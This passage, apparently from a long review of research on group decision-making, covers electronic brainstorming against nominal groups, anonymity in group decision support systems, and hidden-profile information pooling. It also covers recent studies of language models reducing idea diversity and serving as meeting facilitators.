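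The same article describes a successful session at an insurance company that shows why the point is easy to miss. Ten staff typed more than 85 cost-cutting ideas in twenty minutes, or between eight and nine each, and the manager in charge was impressed. Diehl and Stroebe's students, working alone for fifteen minutes on a different kind of question, averaged more than 26. The company never had the ten work separately, so it could not have known what they would have produced that way.

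### The 1999 dispute

*Information Systems Research* published an exchange on this question in 1999. In *Electronic Brainstorming: The Illusion of Productivity*, Pinsonneault, Barki and colleagues (1999) argued that the software's advantages over talking might be too small for groups using it to beat nominal groups. Gallupe, who had led the 1991 and 1992 experiments, was a co-author.

One experiment compared nominal groups, groups that typed anonymously, groups that typed under their names and groups that talked. To include conditions that should favour typing, it also varied whether members already knew one another, whether the topic was socially sensitive and whether the setting contained contextual cues. Anonymous typing, for example, should help most when the topic is awkward to discuss. Overall, nominal groups significantly outperformed all the others, and even in the conditions that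 should have favoured typing, nominal groups did at least as well as those that typed.

Pinsonneault and colleagues suggested that electronic brainstorming adds four losses of its own. Dennis and Williams (2008), in *Group Size Effects in Electronic Brainstorming*, define two that apply to any typing group: typing is slow, and other members' ideas interfere with a person's own thinking. Pinsonneault and colleagues called the method's popularity an "illusion of productivity", since taking part in a busy session feels productive. They thought researchers could be misled too, especially when they measured performance by asking participants how well they had done.

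In reply, *Electronic Brainstorming: Illusions and Patterns of Productivity* (Dennis and Valacich, 1999) conceded that small groups would do no worse, and possibly better, working as nominal groups, but argued that electronic groups of nine or more people clearly outperform both talking groups and nominal groups. *The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity* (Pinsonneault and colleagues, 1999) answered that neither theory nor experiment was strong enough to establish this advantage over nominal groups.

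Removing blocking cannot explain an advantage over nominal groups, because people working alone are not blocked. Dennis and Valacich's explanation therefore has to rely on a process gain from members seeing one another's ideas. One possibility is synergy, in which a colleague's idea prompts one that nobody would otherwise have had. Another is that members who see the list can avoid repeating what is already on it, which would matter more in larger groups.

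To see why, suppose a question has *N* = 100 possible answers and each person working alone thinks of any given answer with probability *p* = 0.2, independently of everyone else. A nominal group of *n* people is then expected to produce

*N* × (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

different ideas. Four people write down about 80 ideas between them, of which 59 are different. Twelve people write down about 240, but only 93 are different, so more than 60% of their entries are repeats. If members of an electronic group of twelve read the list and spend that effort on less obvious answers, they could overtake the nominal group. In a group of four there is much less repetition to save, and the time members spend reading may cost more than it gains.

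*Group, Sub-Group, and Nominal Group Idea Generation* gives some direct support for this. In it, Dennis and Valacich reported two studies in which whole electronic groups produced more and better ideas than the same people divided into sub-groups or working alone. However, these studies came from one side of the dispute, and later reviews have not settled it. Dennis and Williams analysed 21 published articles on group size and gave their view in the subtitle of their longer account, *A Meta-Analysis of Group Size Effects in Electronic Brainstorming* (2007): "More Heads are Better than One". *The Effectiveness of Electronic Brainstorming In an Industrial Setting* (2008) reports that another 2007 meta-analysis, by DeRosa, Smith and Hantula, found no difference between electronic and nominal groups. That result is compatible with either side's position, because an overall average could easily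 show no difference if small electronic groups do worse than nominal groups and large ones do better.

*Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations* (2018), a review, reports that electronic groups of eight or more tend to produce more ideas than smaller ones. People often cite this finding as evidence that large groups suit the software, and it does show that they avoid the blocking that large talking groups suffer. But it is little help in deciding whether people should work together or separately, because twelve people would produce more ideas than four under almost any method.

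### A large group at work

The 2008 report describes an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, that used larger groups than most earlier studies in this literature. For four days, employees used a website to answer a difficult question from the laboratory's president. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in an anonymous group whose members could see and build on each other's ideas. Of the 147 people who signed up, 69 contributed.

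People working alone averaged 6.26 ideas and people in the group 4.66. The difference was about 0.14 of a standard deviation and not statistically significant. Two raters scored the ideas for originality, feasibility and effectiveness on seven-point scales. The people working alone scored significantly higher on all three, which is the opposite of what Dennis and Valacich would expect from a group of about 30.

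The evidence is weaker than one would expect from 69 participants, because the group members could all see the same list and so in effect formed a single interacting group. The experiment therefore compared one group with one nominal group. An unusually good or bad early post could have influenced everyone who read it. The scoring also used each participant's best-rated idea for the day, so a group member who chose not to repeat a colleague's excellent idea would have scored lower for doing what the method intends. A fairer test would have compared the best ideas in the two pooled lists.

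Both sides of the 1999 exchange accept that people in groups of up to about eight should start by working alone. In larger groups, an advantage from typing together is plausible, but it depends on members reading what others post, and the evidence comes from a small set of experiments.

### Whether more ideas means better ideas

Most of these experiments counted ideas, though a committee may need only one good plan. Researchers usually defend this measure by arguing that groups with more ideas also have more good ones. In their first experiment, Diehl and Stroebe had raters score each idea for originality and feasibility, and counted an idea as good if it got the top score on one scale and at least the second-best on the other. Average quality did not differ between real and nominal groups, but nominal groups produced more good ideas (about 13, versus 3 in real groups, when the boys expected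 to be compared individually). The number of good ideas correlated at 0.82 with the total number, and Diehl and Stroebe decided that rating quality in later experiments was not worth the effort.

Barki and Pinsonneault, two of the critics in the 1999 dispute, published a study in 2001 that rated ideas for originality, feasibility and effectiveness. The Sandia researchers borrowed its scoring scheme and cite it as evidence that nominal groups do better than electronic ones. So the critics' case holds for the quality of ideas as well as the number, at least for small groups.

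Even so, good ideas are only useful if the group recognises them. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014) describes experiments in which people chose among the ideas they had generated and preferred feasible ideas to original ones. A group could therefore double its output of original ideas and still choose much the same option. Stroebe and colleagues also found that ideas became more original when people explored one category in depth, which suggests that where a group looks for ideas can matter as much as how many it collects.

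### Ideas from language models

Electronic brainstorming was meant to relieve a shortage of ideas. Language models remove that shortage, since one person with a chatbot can get a hundred ideas in a minute, but another person using the same chatbot may get mostly the same ones. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, access to a model's ideas improved individual writers' short stories but made the stories more alike.

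Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, found the same in earlier experiments by Lee and Chung. Lee and Chung randomly assigned people to work with or without ChatGPT on tasks such as thinking of gifts, designing toys and finding new uses for household items. Each person submitted one idea. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, outside judges rated the ideas of ChatGPT users as more creative than those of people working unaided or with a search engine.

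Meincke and colleagues compared the same ideas with one another. In one task, participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among the ChatGPT users, 94% of the ideas shared concepts with someone else's, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea from the unaided participants was unique. HR Dive, a trade news site, reports that ChatGPT narrowed the range of ideas in all five experiments.

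Because the participants worked separately, each condition amounted to one large nominal group. The same formula shows what happens when the members' ideas become more alike. Suppose that, unaided, each person thinks of 8 ideas out of 100 equally likely ones. With a model's help, each produces 10, but these come from only 60 of the 100.

| People pooled | Different ideas, unaided | Different ideas, with the model |
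|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 28 | 31 |
| 8 | 49 | 46 |
| 12 | 63 | 53 |

The model helps each person and a group of four, but a group of eight does worse with it. An experiment on search engines found a similar reversal. In *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* (2025), participants listed uses for an everyday object with or without Google, and the researchers built nominal groups of 1 to 20 people by drawing 10,000 random samples at each size. For an umbrella, groups of Google users had more distinct ideas at sizes up to eight, and groups without Google had more from nine upwards. For a shield, where Google was less help, people did better without it at every size. An experimenter who tested only individuals would have recommended Google for the umbrella task and missed that larger groups did worse with it.

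Meincke suggested in *Knowledge at Wharton* that teams could recover variety by coming up with their own ideas before consulting a model and by using several models. Terwiesch added that they should vary their prompts. The evidence for these remedies is mixed. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts designed to push models away from obvious answers. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas pooled across models remained similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology. Asking five models may therefore add less variety than asking five people.

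There is better evidence for starting with human ideas. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compared pools of metaphors from people with pools from language models that played invented people. The models' pools were less varied than every human pool. Making the models' output more random increased its variety but made it less fluent. Human participants who worked in their native language had more varied ideas than the other participants. When the researchers included explanations that an AI had polished, this difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant, because the polishing made the wording more alike. The researchers recommend that people produce the ideas and AI refine the expression.

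A model can also prompt people during the session and leave the ideas to them. *Cueing the Crowd* (Rayan and colleagues, 2025), cited in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), gave groups in different kinds of meeting conversational cues written by a language model, and the cues increased the range of topics that the groups' ideas covered. This is closer to what a human facilitator does when a discussion gets stuck on one theme. The result is encouraging because the range narrowed in the ChatGPT experiments, where people took their ideas from the model. A company considering such a tool would still want to compare its groups with people who received the same cues while working alone, since individuals have so often outperformed groups that talk.

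## Experiments on anonymity

Electronic brainstorming software usually hides who typed each comment, and practitioners in particular have promoted this as one of its main benefits. Experiments that vary only whether names appear find that anonymous groups write somewhat more and criticise far more, but their decisions are no better.

### The case for hiding names

Supporters of anonymity argue that status and fear of judgement keep some group members from speaking. For example, a junior engineer may know that a supplier will miss the launch date a department head has proposed, but keep quiet because contradicting the head is risky. The group then approves the date. Supporters argue that removing names takes away both obstacles, so more members speak and the group decides better because it hears facts it would otherwise have missed.

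Rains (2005), in *Leveling the Organizational Playing Field—Virtually*, pooled 48 experiments and found that groups using a GDSS had more equal participation and influence than groups meeting face to face, and that single members dominated them less. Anonymity could explain these results, but members of GDSS groups also type at the same time, which stops anyone from holding the floor whether or not names appear. Comparing a GDSS with an ordinary meeting therefore cannot isolate the effect of anonymity. To do that, researchers have to give two sets of groups the same software and show names to only one of them.

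In his master's thesis for the US Air Force, *Influence of Anonymity in a Group Problem-Solving Environment*, Sylvester (2000) found that groups that talked face to face made better decisions and agreed more than groups that typed. He had labeled the comments of some typing groups and put matching placards on their desks, so that everyone could see who wrote what. Those groups also did worse than the face-to-face groups, so he concluded that anonymity could not explain the difference.

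### What members write when their names are hidden

Diehl and Stroebe's experiment with listening judges showed that fear of judgement makes people hold back. In *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task*, Jessup, Connolly and Galegher (1990) found that anonymous members wrote more comments than named ones, were more critical and probing, and more often built on other people's ideas.

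In *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups*, Connolly, Jessup and Valacich (1990) varied the tone of the discussion as well as anonymity. In each group, a confederate (someone secretly working for the experimenters) typed either supportive or critical comments. Anonymous groups with a critical confederate produced the largest number of original solutions and comments. Named groups with a supportive confederate produced the fewest of both, yet they were the most satisfied and thought themselves the most effective. The average quality and rarity of the solutions did not differ between conditions, so the anonymous, criticised groups gained only in number.

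Evidence that anonymity helps lower-status members in particular is weaker. In a 1995 experiment by Weisband, Schneider and Connolly, groups of mixed status discussed ethical dilemmas, and anonymity did not affect who took part or who had influence. McLeod (1997), in *A Comprehensive Model of Anonymity in Computer-Supported Group Decision Making*, suggests that this may be partly because the groups were students brought together for the study. Such groups have no one like a department head, whom members must keep working with afterwards.

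Anonymity also hides idleness. Sylvester cites a 1981 study by Williams and colleagues in which people stopped slacking once they believed others could identify their individual output. Anonymous groups can also drift off task. Jessup and George described an anonymous session in which one member typed silly comments and a second joined in. The third member pleaded with them to get back to work, then gave up and joined them.

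### Guessing who wrote a comment

Removing names does not always hide who wrote a comment. Hayne, Pollard and Rice (2003) had run more than 200 anonymous meetings and noticed people trying to work out during breaks who had said what. In *Identification of Comment Authorship in Anonymous Group Support Systems*, they tested how well people could do this. Their participants were 124 MBA students in 32 groups of three to five, who had already worked together for about four months on average. Each group spent 45 minutes typing anonymous comments on workplace ethics, such as whether an employer may secretly read staff email. The members then guessed who had written each of a sample of the comments, and the researchers checked the guesses against the workstation logs.

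The guesses were right 60% of the time, compared with about 35% by chance. Students could leave a guess blank if they were unsure, and accuracy falls to 43% if blanks count as errors. Humorous comments were the easiest to attribute, with 68% of guesses correct, while long or vivid comments were no easier than others. Students who had communicated more with their group guessed slightly better, but this explained only 4% of the variation in accuracy. Some said they had relied on grammar or "the way they write".

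Hayne and colleagues describe an earlier field study of seven groups of 13 to 26 people who had worked together for five years on average. Members correctly guessed who had written an anonymous contribution 12% of the time, against 6% by chance. Hiding names therefore protects members much better in a large group than in a committee of four, where each member has only three colleagues to choose from.

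The MBA students guessed at authorship because the researchers asked them to and promised recognition to the most accurate, so the experiment does not show how often people guess unprompted or whether their guesses change the group's decision. Hayne and colleagues worry most about wrong guesses. A group might dismiss a good idea because members wrongly credit it to a newcomer, which is the bias that anonymity is meant to prevent.

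Members may also doubt that they are anonymous even when they are. McLeod reports that in two experiments from 1990, anonymous members were on average unsure whether others could trace their comments. In another study, 76% of anonymous participants said they could not tell who had written what, yet 82% were unsure whether others could. The engineer in the example may therefore stay silent even if nobody could have identified who wrote the comment.

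### Effects on decisions

*Social processes and group decision making* (Postmes and Lea, 2000) is the most direct test of the whole argument. It covers 12 independent studies of groups using a GDSS, with 1,432 participants in 332 groups. The researchers in these studies varied anonymity, usually by attaching names to comments or leaving them off. Postmes and Lea ran a separate meta-analysis for each of six outcomes. The table gives the average correlation between anonymity and each outcome, with positive numbers meaning that anonymous groups scored higher.

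| Outcome | Correlation | 95% confidence interval | Studies | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | −0.02 | −0.14 to 0.12 | 8 | 220 |
| Number of original solutions | 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.20 | 10 | 298 |
| Satisfaction | −0.01 | −0.26 to 0.13 | 7 | 223 |
| Members' rating of effectiveness | −0.28 | −0.81 to 0.26 | 3 | 65 |
| Total comments | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.37 | 9 | 197 |
| Critical remarks | 0.51 | 0.13 to 0.82 | 6 | 160 |

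Postmes and Lea found no support for the claim that anonymity improves group decisions. The only reliable effect was that anonymous groups wrote more, especially more criticism. The pooled data leave little room for a medium-sized benefit to decision quality, since the top of the interval, 0.12, corresponds to a gain of only about a quarter of a standard deviation. A null result from a single small experiment usually can't rule out a benefit of that size.

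The evidence that anonymity improves idea generation is less clear. McLeod reviewed much the same literature three years earlier and concluded that, on balance, anonymous groups produced more and better ideas than named ones. Postmes and Lea's average effect was positive but not statistically significant, and the confidence interval is consistent with a modest benefit. The strongest result in favour of anonymity came from a study that compared comments labelled only with a terminal number with unlabelled comments.

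The lower effectiveness rating rests on three studies. Although Postmes and Lea report it as significant, its confidence interval includes zero.

The rise in criticism under anonymity was large but inconsistent, contrary to the prediction that there would be none. In four comparisons where members could see one another, the correlation between anonymity and criticism ranged from about 0.33 to 0.66. In the three where they could not, it was 0.45, 0.23 and −0.57. A 1991 experiment by Jessup and Tansik contributed one result to each set. Its anonymous members criticised more than named ones when they sat close together and less when they were apart. This pattern fits poorly with the common explanation that anonymity removes people's inhibitions, since that effect should be strongest when people are completely hidden. But the contrast between the two sets depends heavily on the one negative result.

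None of the studies recorded what people were criticising. Postmes and Lea suggest that some were complaining about the software, because the groups that criticised most also rated it least effective. The correlation was −0.97 but came from only three studies. The later experiment by Hayne and colleagues gives the suggestion little support, at least for one group of students, because raters classed only 21 of 1,107 anonymous comments as remarks about the system.

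Most of the groups in this meta-analysis were made up of strangers who met for no more than 30 or 40 minutes, often to brainstorm. The results show that hiding names does not improve decisions in general, but they are weaker evidence about teams whose members are afraid of their manager, because few people in these groups had much to fear from speaking openly.

### Speaking up and being heard

More criticism should help a group only if the group takes notice of it. *The Eyes Have It* (McLeod, Baron and colleagues, 1997) tested this with an investment decision that had a hidden profile. Some groups met face to face, some typed under their names and some typed anonymously. Members in the minority argued their case most often when they were anonymous, but they changed other members' private opinions and the group's decision most often when they spoke face to face.

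If the engineer typed the warning about the supplier anonymously, the others would not know who was objecting or how strongly that person felt, and they might reasonably wonder whether the writer knew anything about suppliers. Names indicate expertise as well as rank, so software that hides names hides both. An author also risks nothing by posting an unsigned comment, so readers have less reason to think the author is sure of it.

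Typing probably weakens the influence of both majorities and dissenters. In *The Impact of Individualism--Collectivism, Social Presence, and Group Diversity*, a study of 183 groups, Zhang, Lowry and colleagues found that communicating by computer can reduce a majority's influence over dissenters. This protects dissenters from pressure, but the experiment by McLeod and colleagues suggests that typing also makes them less persuasive.

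In some circumstances the protection of anonymity seems to outweigh its drawbacks. Dennis, Hilmer and Taylor (1997), in *Information Exchange and Use in GSS and Verbal Group Decision Making*, found that when opinion was split between a majority and a minority, groups with a GDSS exchanged more information and made better decisions than groups without one. Without such a split, the GDSS groups still exchanged more information but made worse decisions. The study tested the whole system, so these results cannot be attributed to anonymity specifically. They do show that a group can collect more information without using it well, so the last step in the argument for anonymity, from more information to better decisions, can fail.

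McLeod (2000), *Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making*, tested whether anonymity prevents agreement by reducing members' ability to persuade one another. It compared anonymous and named groups that made a joint decision by typing, and found that anonymity had no significant effect on how many groups reached consensus. The anonymous groups partly made up for what the software had removed by writing more persuasively, spending more effort managing the discussion and finding ways to label one another. McLeod's 1997 review covered four earlier experiments in which groups had to choose an option, and these also found little effect of anonymity on discussions or outcomes. Only one of the four measured decision quality, and it found no difference.

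### Anonymity and group norms

Supporters of anonymity assume that a group influences its members mainly by watching them and punishing dissent, so hiding names should weaken that influence. Postmes and Lea dispute this using the *social identity model of deindividuation effects*, which Lea, Spears and colleagues developed in the 1990s. According to the model, anonymity has two effects, which can work against each other.

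The first effect is on accountability. Members who cannot be traced need not fear reprisals, so they are freer to ignore norms they dislike. Supporters of anonymity have this effect in mind. The second effect is on how members see one another. When personal details disappear, people notice individuals less and the group more, and they come to think of themselves as, say, "we engineers". If they identify with the group, they follow its norms more closely, because they see those norms as their own.

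Which effect prevails depends on whether members accept the norm. Anonymity may lead staff to voice their objections if they resent a rule that nobody questions the schedule, but it could make the engineer less likely to mention the supplier if the team is proud of always meeting its deadlines.

Older experiments also found that the effect of anonymity depends on the situation. Researchers disguised participants and asked them to give electric shocks to a confederate. Participants in nurses' uniforms gave fewer shocks than those in Ku Klux Klan robes. Both costumes hid participants' individual appearance, but they suggested different ways to behave.

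*The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts* (Huang and Li, 2016) pooled 23 correlations from 13 articles and found that anonymity increased conformity, with a small average correlation of 0.16. Individual correlations ranged from −0.41 to 0.76. Hiding members' pictures had a correlation of 0.33 with conformity, while putting members in separate rooms (0.05) or withholding personal details such as hobbies (0.04) had no reliable effect. Anonymity also increased conformity more when participants knew that a rival group existed (0.22) than when they did not (0.10).

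These results support the idea that anonymity can strengthen norms, but they do not apply directly to a decision room, where members can usually see one another and the software hides only who wrote each comment. None of Huang and Li's three types of anonymity matches that arrangement. The type with the clearest effect, hidden pictures, has no equivalent in a shared room.

The closest evidence from colleagues is a 1989 experiment by Hiltz, Turoff and Johnson, in which managers from one company discussed choices that involved risk. Groups that used pen names chose less risky options than groups that used real names. The company had a conservative culture, so the social identity account would explain the result as anonymity strengthening a shared norm. McLeod suggests instead that, because the managers knew each other, they may have suspected that colleagues could recognise them and therefore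 given answers the company would approve of. Both explanations fit the result, and under either one, pen names did not free the managers from the company's expectations.

### Colleagues, strangers and language models

In online trials of LLM facilitators, the participants are typically strangers using pseudonyms. No one in the group is their manager, knows their writing style, or will later hold a comment against them. Because every condition is already anonymous, comparing groups with and without a model cannot show how anonymity affects colleagues, or whether a facilitator that works for strangers would work for a team in which people hold back.

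A model could, however, provide a kind of anonymity that the older software could not. Hayne's students recognised one another through jokes, grammar and turns of phrase, which remain when a program only deletes the name. A model could restate each comment in the same plain style before the group sees it, or combine several members' objections into one summary. In the metaphor experiment, AI polishing made people's wording more alike, and here that would help to conceal who wrote a comment.

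Having a language model reword objections would not solve the problem that McLeod and colleagues found, and might make it worse. A reworded objection has no visible author, and the model may soften it or drop the detail that might have persuaded a reader. Members could also give the text more weight because a machine wrote it, and the model's wording would then influence the group's decision. A summary that merges objections hides how many people hold them, which a group may need to know before it changes its mind.

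A proper test of this would need standing teams and at least four conditions: named comments, unnamed comments, unnamed comments that a model has reworded, and reworded comments with the names restored. The last condition is needed to separate the effect of rewording from the effect of hiding the author. Researchers would have to measure the quality of the decision, how often members can guess who wrote a comment, and how much a minority's arguments change other members' opinions.

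## Experiments on sharing information before a choice

Groups overlook facts that individual members hold, even when nobody has a reason to withhold them. Psychologists have shown this with the hidden profile, a task that requires members to pool different facts. Anonymity may therefore not be enough to bring out these facts, as its supporters expect it to. Software has often led groups to exchange more of the facts their members hold, but it has not reliably improved their choices.

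### How a hidden profile works

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the experiment on which later studies built. In its example, three people, X, Y and Z, must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A, four favour B, and all eleven are equally convincing.

| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B | Option these facts favour |
|---|---|---|---|
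| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1 to b4 | A, by 7 to 4 |

If the three voted before any discussion, they would choose B unanimously. Everyone already knows all of B's advantages, so a thorough discussion could only strengthen the case for A.

In these experiments, "best" means only the option that most of the group's combined information supports. Researchers can score the choice because they wrote the information themselves.

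The arrangement is also extreme. If the facts for B had been private too, with each member knowing three facts for A and two for B, everyone would have leaned towards A from the start and a vote would have picked the right option. Researchers use hidden profiles because discussion matters most there, so the failure rates in these experiments probably overstate how often ordinary committees choose wrongly.

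### The student president experiment

Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive, four neutral and four negative attributes. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative ones. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all four of A's negative attributes but only two of the eight positive ones, though the four members together had all eight. The experimenters told everyone that the other members might have different information. They collected the descriptions before the discussion, so members had to rely on memory.

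Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups whose members had read different parts, 18% chose A, which is worse than picking a candidate at random. Discussion did not correct the members' first impressions. In the groups whose information favoured B, individual support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it, and support for A fell from 25% to 20%.

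The candidate with the most supporters at the start, alone or tied, won in 52 of the 56 groups that reached a decision. Seven groups with divided information chose A, and each included at least two members who had preferred A before anyone spoke. Stasser and Titus had also expected groups split between B and C to examine the candidates more thoroughly. But the split groups chose A 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups that leaned towards B, a difference that was not statistically significant.

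### Why groups miss the best option

One cause is that a fact known to everyone is more likely to come up. Suppose each member mentions any fact he or she knows with probability *p*, independently of the others. A private fact then comes up with probability *p*, but a fact that all three members know comes up with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>.

If *p* is 0.3, these probabilities are 0.30 and 0.66. In the worked example, the group would hear an average of 2.5 facts for A and 2.6 for B, even though its members together know seven for A and four for B. If *p* is 0.5, the averages are 3.9 and 3.5, so a more thorough discussion would put A ahead.

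The same arithmetic applies if *p* is the chance of remembering a fact. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) paid participants for finding the best candidate and told them how much each attribute was worth, so members had no reason to disagree about values. Groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. Lightle and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to memory, because other members can supply a shared fact that one member forgets but not a fact that only that member was given.

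Shared facts also come up repeatedly, and repetition affects judgement even when it adds nothing new. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018), people listened alone to descriptions of four applicants for a room in a shared flat. Without repetition, listeners rated applicant C at 59 out of 100 and applicant B at 46. When the recording repeated B's good points and C's bad ones, B scored 56 and C 49. Listeners warned to ignore repetitions still preferred B, by 60 to 52.

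The second cause is that members argue for the option they already prefer. Suppose X, Y and Z, who all start out favouring B, mention each fact for B with probability 0.4 and each fact for A with probability 0.2. On average, the group would then hear about 3.1 facts for B and 1.7 for A. Stasser and Titus found signs of this in the groups with divided information. After the discussion, members of these groups recalled more of the winner's good points, most of which they had read beforehand, but no more of the bad points, which other members could have told them.

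Stating preferences early seems to be particularly harmful. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, describe two experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt. In one, 40% of groups that exchanged facts before preferences found the best option, compared with 7% of groups that began with preferences. In the other, the group members were fictitious, and participants found the best option 28% of the time when they received false reports of those members' preferences, compared with 61% when they received none. Knowing colleagues' preferences can therefore mislead people even when nobody argues for them. Opening a decision-room meeting with a straw poll may have the same effect.

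Finally, members discount facts that go against their preference. They tend to rate information that supports their existing view as better, and the colleague who mentions it as more competent. Faulmüller and colleagues calculated in 2010 that, because of this bias, almost half of all groups would fail a hidden profile even if their members exchanged every fact. A facilitator who only asks people to share more would not correct this bias.

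### What happened when groups used computers

*Information Exchange and Use in Group Decision Making* (Dennis, 1996) provides the clearest evidence that sharing facts is not enough. Groups that discussed a hidden profile aloud exchanged only a small part of their information and chose badly. Groups using a GDSS exchanged about 50% more, which was enough for every one of them to identify the best option, but only one did.

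Dennis offered four possible explanations. Members may have been unable to fit new facts into what they already knew, or how they used the software may have interfered with their thinking. Anonymity and slow feedback may have made the facts less credible, or text on a screen may have been less noticeable than speech. The experiment compared whole systems, so it cannot separate these explanations.

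The 1997 experiment by Dennis and colleagues also points to the way groups use information. A GDSS helped groups whose members disagreed and harmed groups whose members did not. They concluded that the harmed groups did badly mainly because members did not process the information they received. Where a minority disagreed with the majority, the software enabled the minority to overcome the group's inertia. Perhaps unfamiliar facts influence a decision when someone in the group already has a reason to press them. That would fit the student president experiment, in which the successful groups all began with at least two supporters of the best candidate.

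Graetz and colleagues, whose chat groups did worst on the weapon-system task, made the facts much easier to weigh. Each member had a checklist showing which of ten criteria each of three proposals met, with some entries blank. The experimenters let members keep their checklists during the discussion and told them to weight the criteria equally. On every member's checklist, Franklin's proposal met five criteria, Cape's four and Starlight's two. On the combined checklists, Starlight's met eight, Cape's six and Franklin's five, so the correct ranking was the reverse of the one each member started with. The experimenters randomly assigned 37 groups to three ways of communicating.

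| | Face to face | Telephone | Electronic chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Groups with the correct ranking | 92% | 100% | 45% |
| Average minutes to decide | 6.1 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| Mental demand (0 to 19) | 8.1 | 8.4 | 12.3 |
| Effort (0 to 19) | 6.6 | 6.4 | 11.6 |
| Frustration (0 to 19) | 4.5 | 3.8 | 7.0 |

Every group that found the correct ranking went through the criteria one by one and recorded which proposals met each. Three of the seven unsuccessful groups only compared members' totals, which could not work because the totals were all the same. The other four, all chat groups, understood that they had to combine the checklists. Some tried to type out a table, but the program did not let them edit a line after sending it. Chat groups also checked facts with one another less. Requests for confirmation and replies to them made up 19% of their statements, compared with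 about 30% in the groups that spoke.

All 148 participants said they agreed with their group's ranking, including the 28 in groups that got it wrong.

The chat groups in this task had trouble assembling the facts, and Graetz and colleagues reasonably suggested giving them a shared spreadsheet. A spreadsheet suits a problem that people can solve by counting. The members of Dennis's GDSS groups, however, had exchanged enough facts and still did not act on them.

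Hedlund (1993), in *Computer-Mediated versus Face-to-Face Communication in Hierarchical Team Decision Making*, studied teams in which a leader and staff with different expertise judged how threatening an aircraft was. Members participated more equally in teams that communicated by computer, but these teams were less well informed and less accurate than teams that met in person.

*Zooming in and Zoning out* (Javalagi, Harris-Watson and DeChurch, 2023) tested video instead of typed discussion, giving 175 student teams half an hour to decide which of three planets humans could best colonise. Eighteen of the 60 teams that met in person without masks (30%) chose correctly, compared with 8 of 96 on Zoom (8%) and 3 of 19 in person with face masks (16%). Only the difference between Zoom and unmasked meetings was statistically significant.

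These teams worked before, during and after the pandemic's remote teaching and were not randomly assigned to a medium, so students in 2020 may have done worse for reasons unrelated to Zoom. In the randomised experiment, telephone groups did as well as those that met in person, which is some reason to be cautious about blaming distance. Meeting in person is not much of a remedy either, since even the unmasked teams in the planet task did no better than chance.

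### Pooled results on information sharing

The largest review of hidden profiles is a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which covers 65 studies from 25 years. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions, reports that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information. It also notes that larger groups typically talk longer and spend more of the discussion on shared facts, but don't necessarily decide better.

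Lu and colleagues compared two ways of measuring how well a group pools information. *Information coverage* is the share of the private facts that the group mentions. *Discussion focus* is the share of the discussion that concerns private facts. If X, Y and Z mentioned all six private facts once and spent the rest of an hour on B's advantages, they would have full coverage but poor focus. If they discussed only a2 for the hour, they would have excellent focus but cover only one of the six facts.

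Nicholson and colleagues report that decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with coverage and only 0.25 with focus. Similarly, *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) reports an earlier experiment in which groups choosing between two professors discussed shared facts more, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A facilitator should therefore worry less about people repeating familiar points than about whether any private fact remains unsaid. A correlation of 0.56 leaves about two-thirds of the variation in decision quality unexplained, so it is consistent with the behavior of Dennis's groups, which heard the facts and ignored them.

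Lu and colleagues also found that the communication medium did not affect how much private information groups pooled or how well they decided. That average is hard to reconcile with the large gap between chat and telephone, but it may combine results from media that help groups and media that harm them.

Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues separated these media in their review of 94 studies of information sharing. Highly virtual teams, which relied on tools such as email and shared databases, exchanged more private information than face-to-face teams (corrected correlation of 0.43, from six studies). Teams using video, telephone or instant messaging did not differ reliably from face-to-face teams. However, highly virtual teams shared less information overall than teams using video or telephone, though only three studies made that comparison.

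The review also examined which kind of sharing went with good performance.

| | Correlation of private-fact sharing with performance | Correlation of open sharing with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face teams | 0.43 (26 studies) | 0.28 (21 studies) |
| Virtual teams | 0.33 (4 studies) | 0.46 (11 studies) |

Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that open communication matters more in virtual teams because it builds the trust that people develop more easily in person. The pattern also fits Dennis's finding that facts on a screen influence decisions less, but the evidence for private facts in virtual teams comes from only four studies. The categories are also broad. Instant messaging is grouped with the telephone, although the two produced the worst and best results, respectively, in the experiment by Graetz and colleagues.

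### What a machine would have to do

Getting a group to discuss more facts does not always lead its members to weigh them. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues assigned each member of a three-person group to argue for a different candidate. These groups discussed more shared and unshared information than groups without this procedure, but did not make better decisions.

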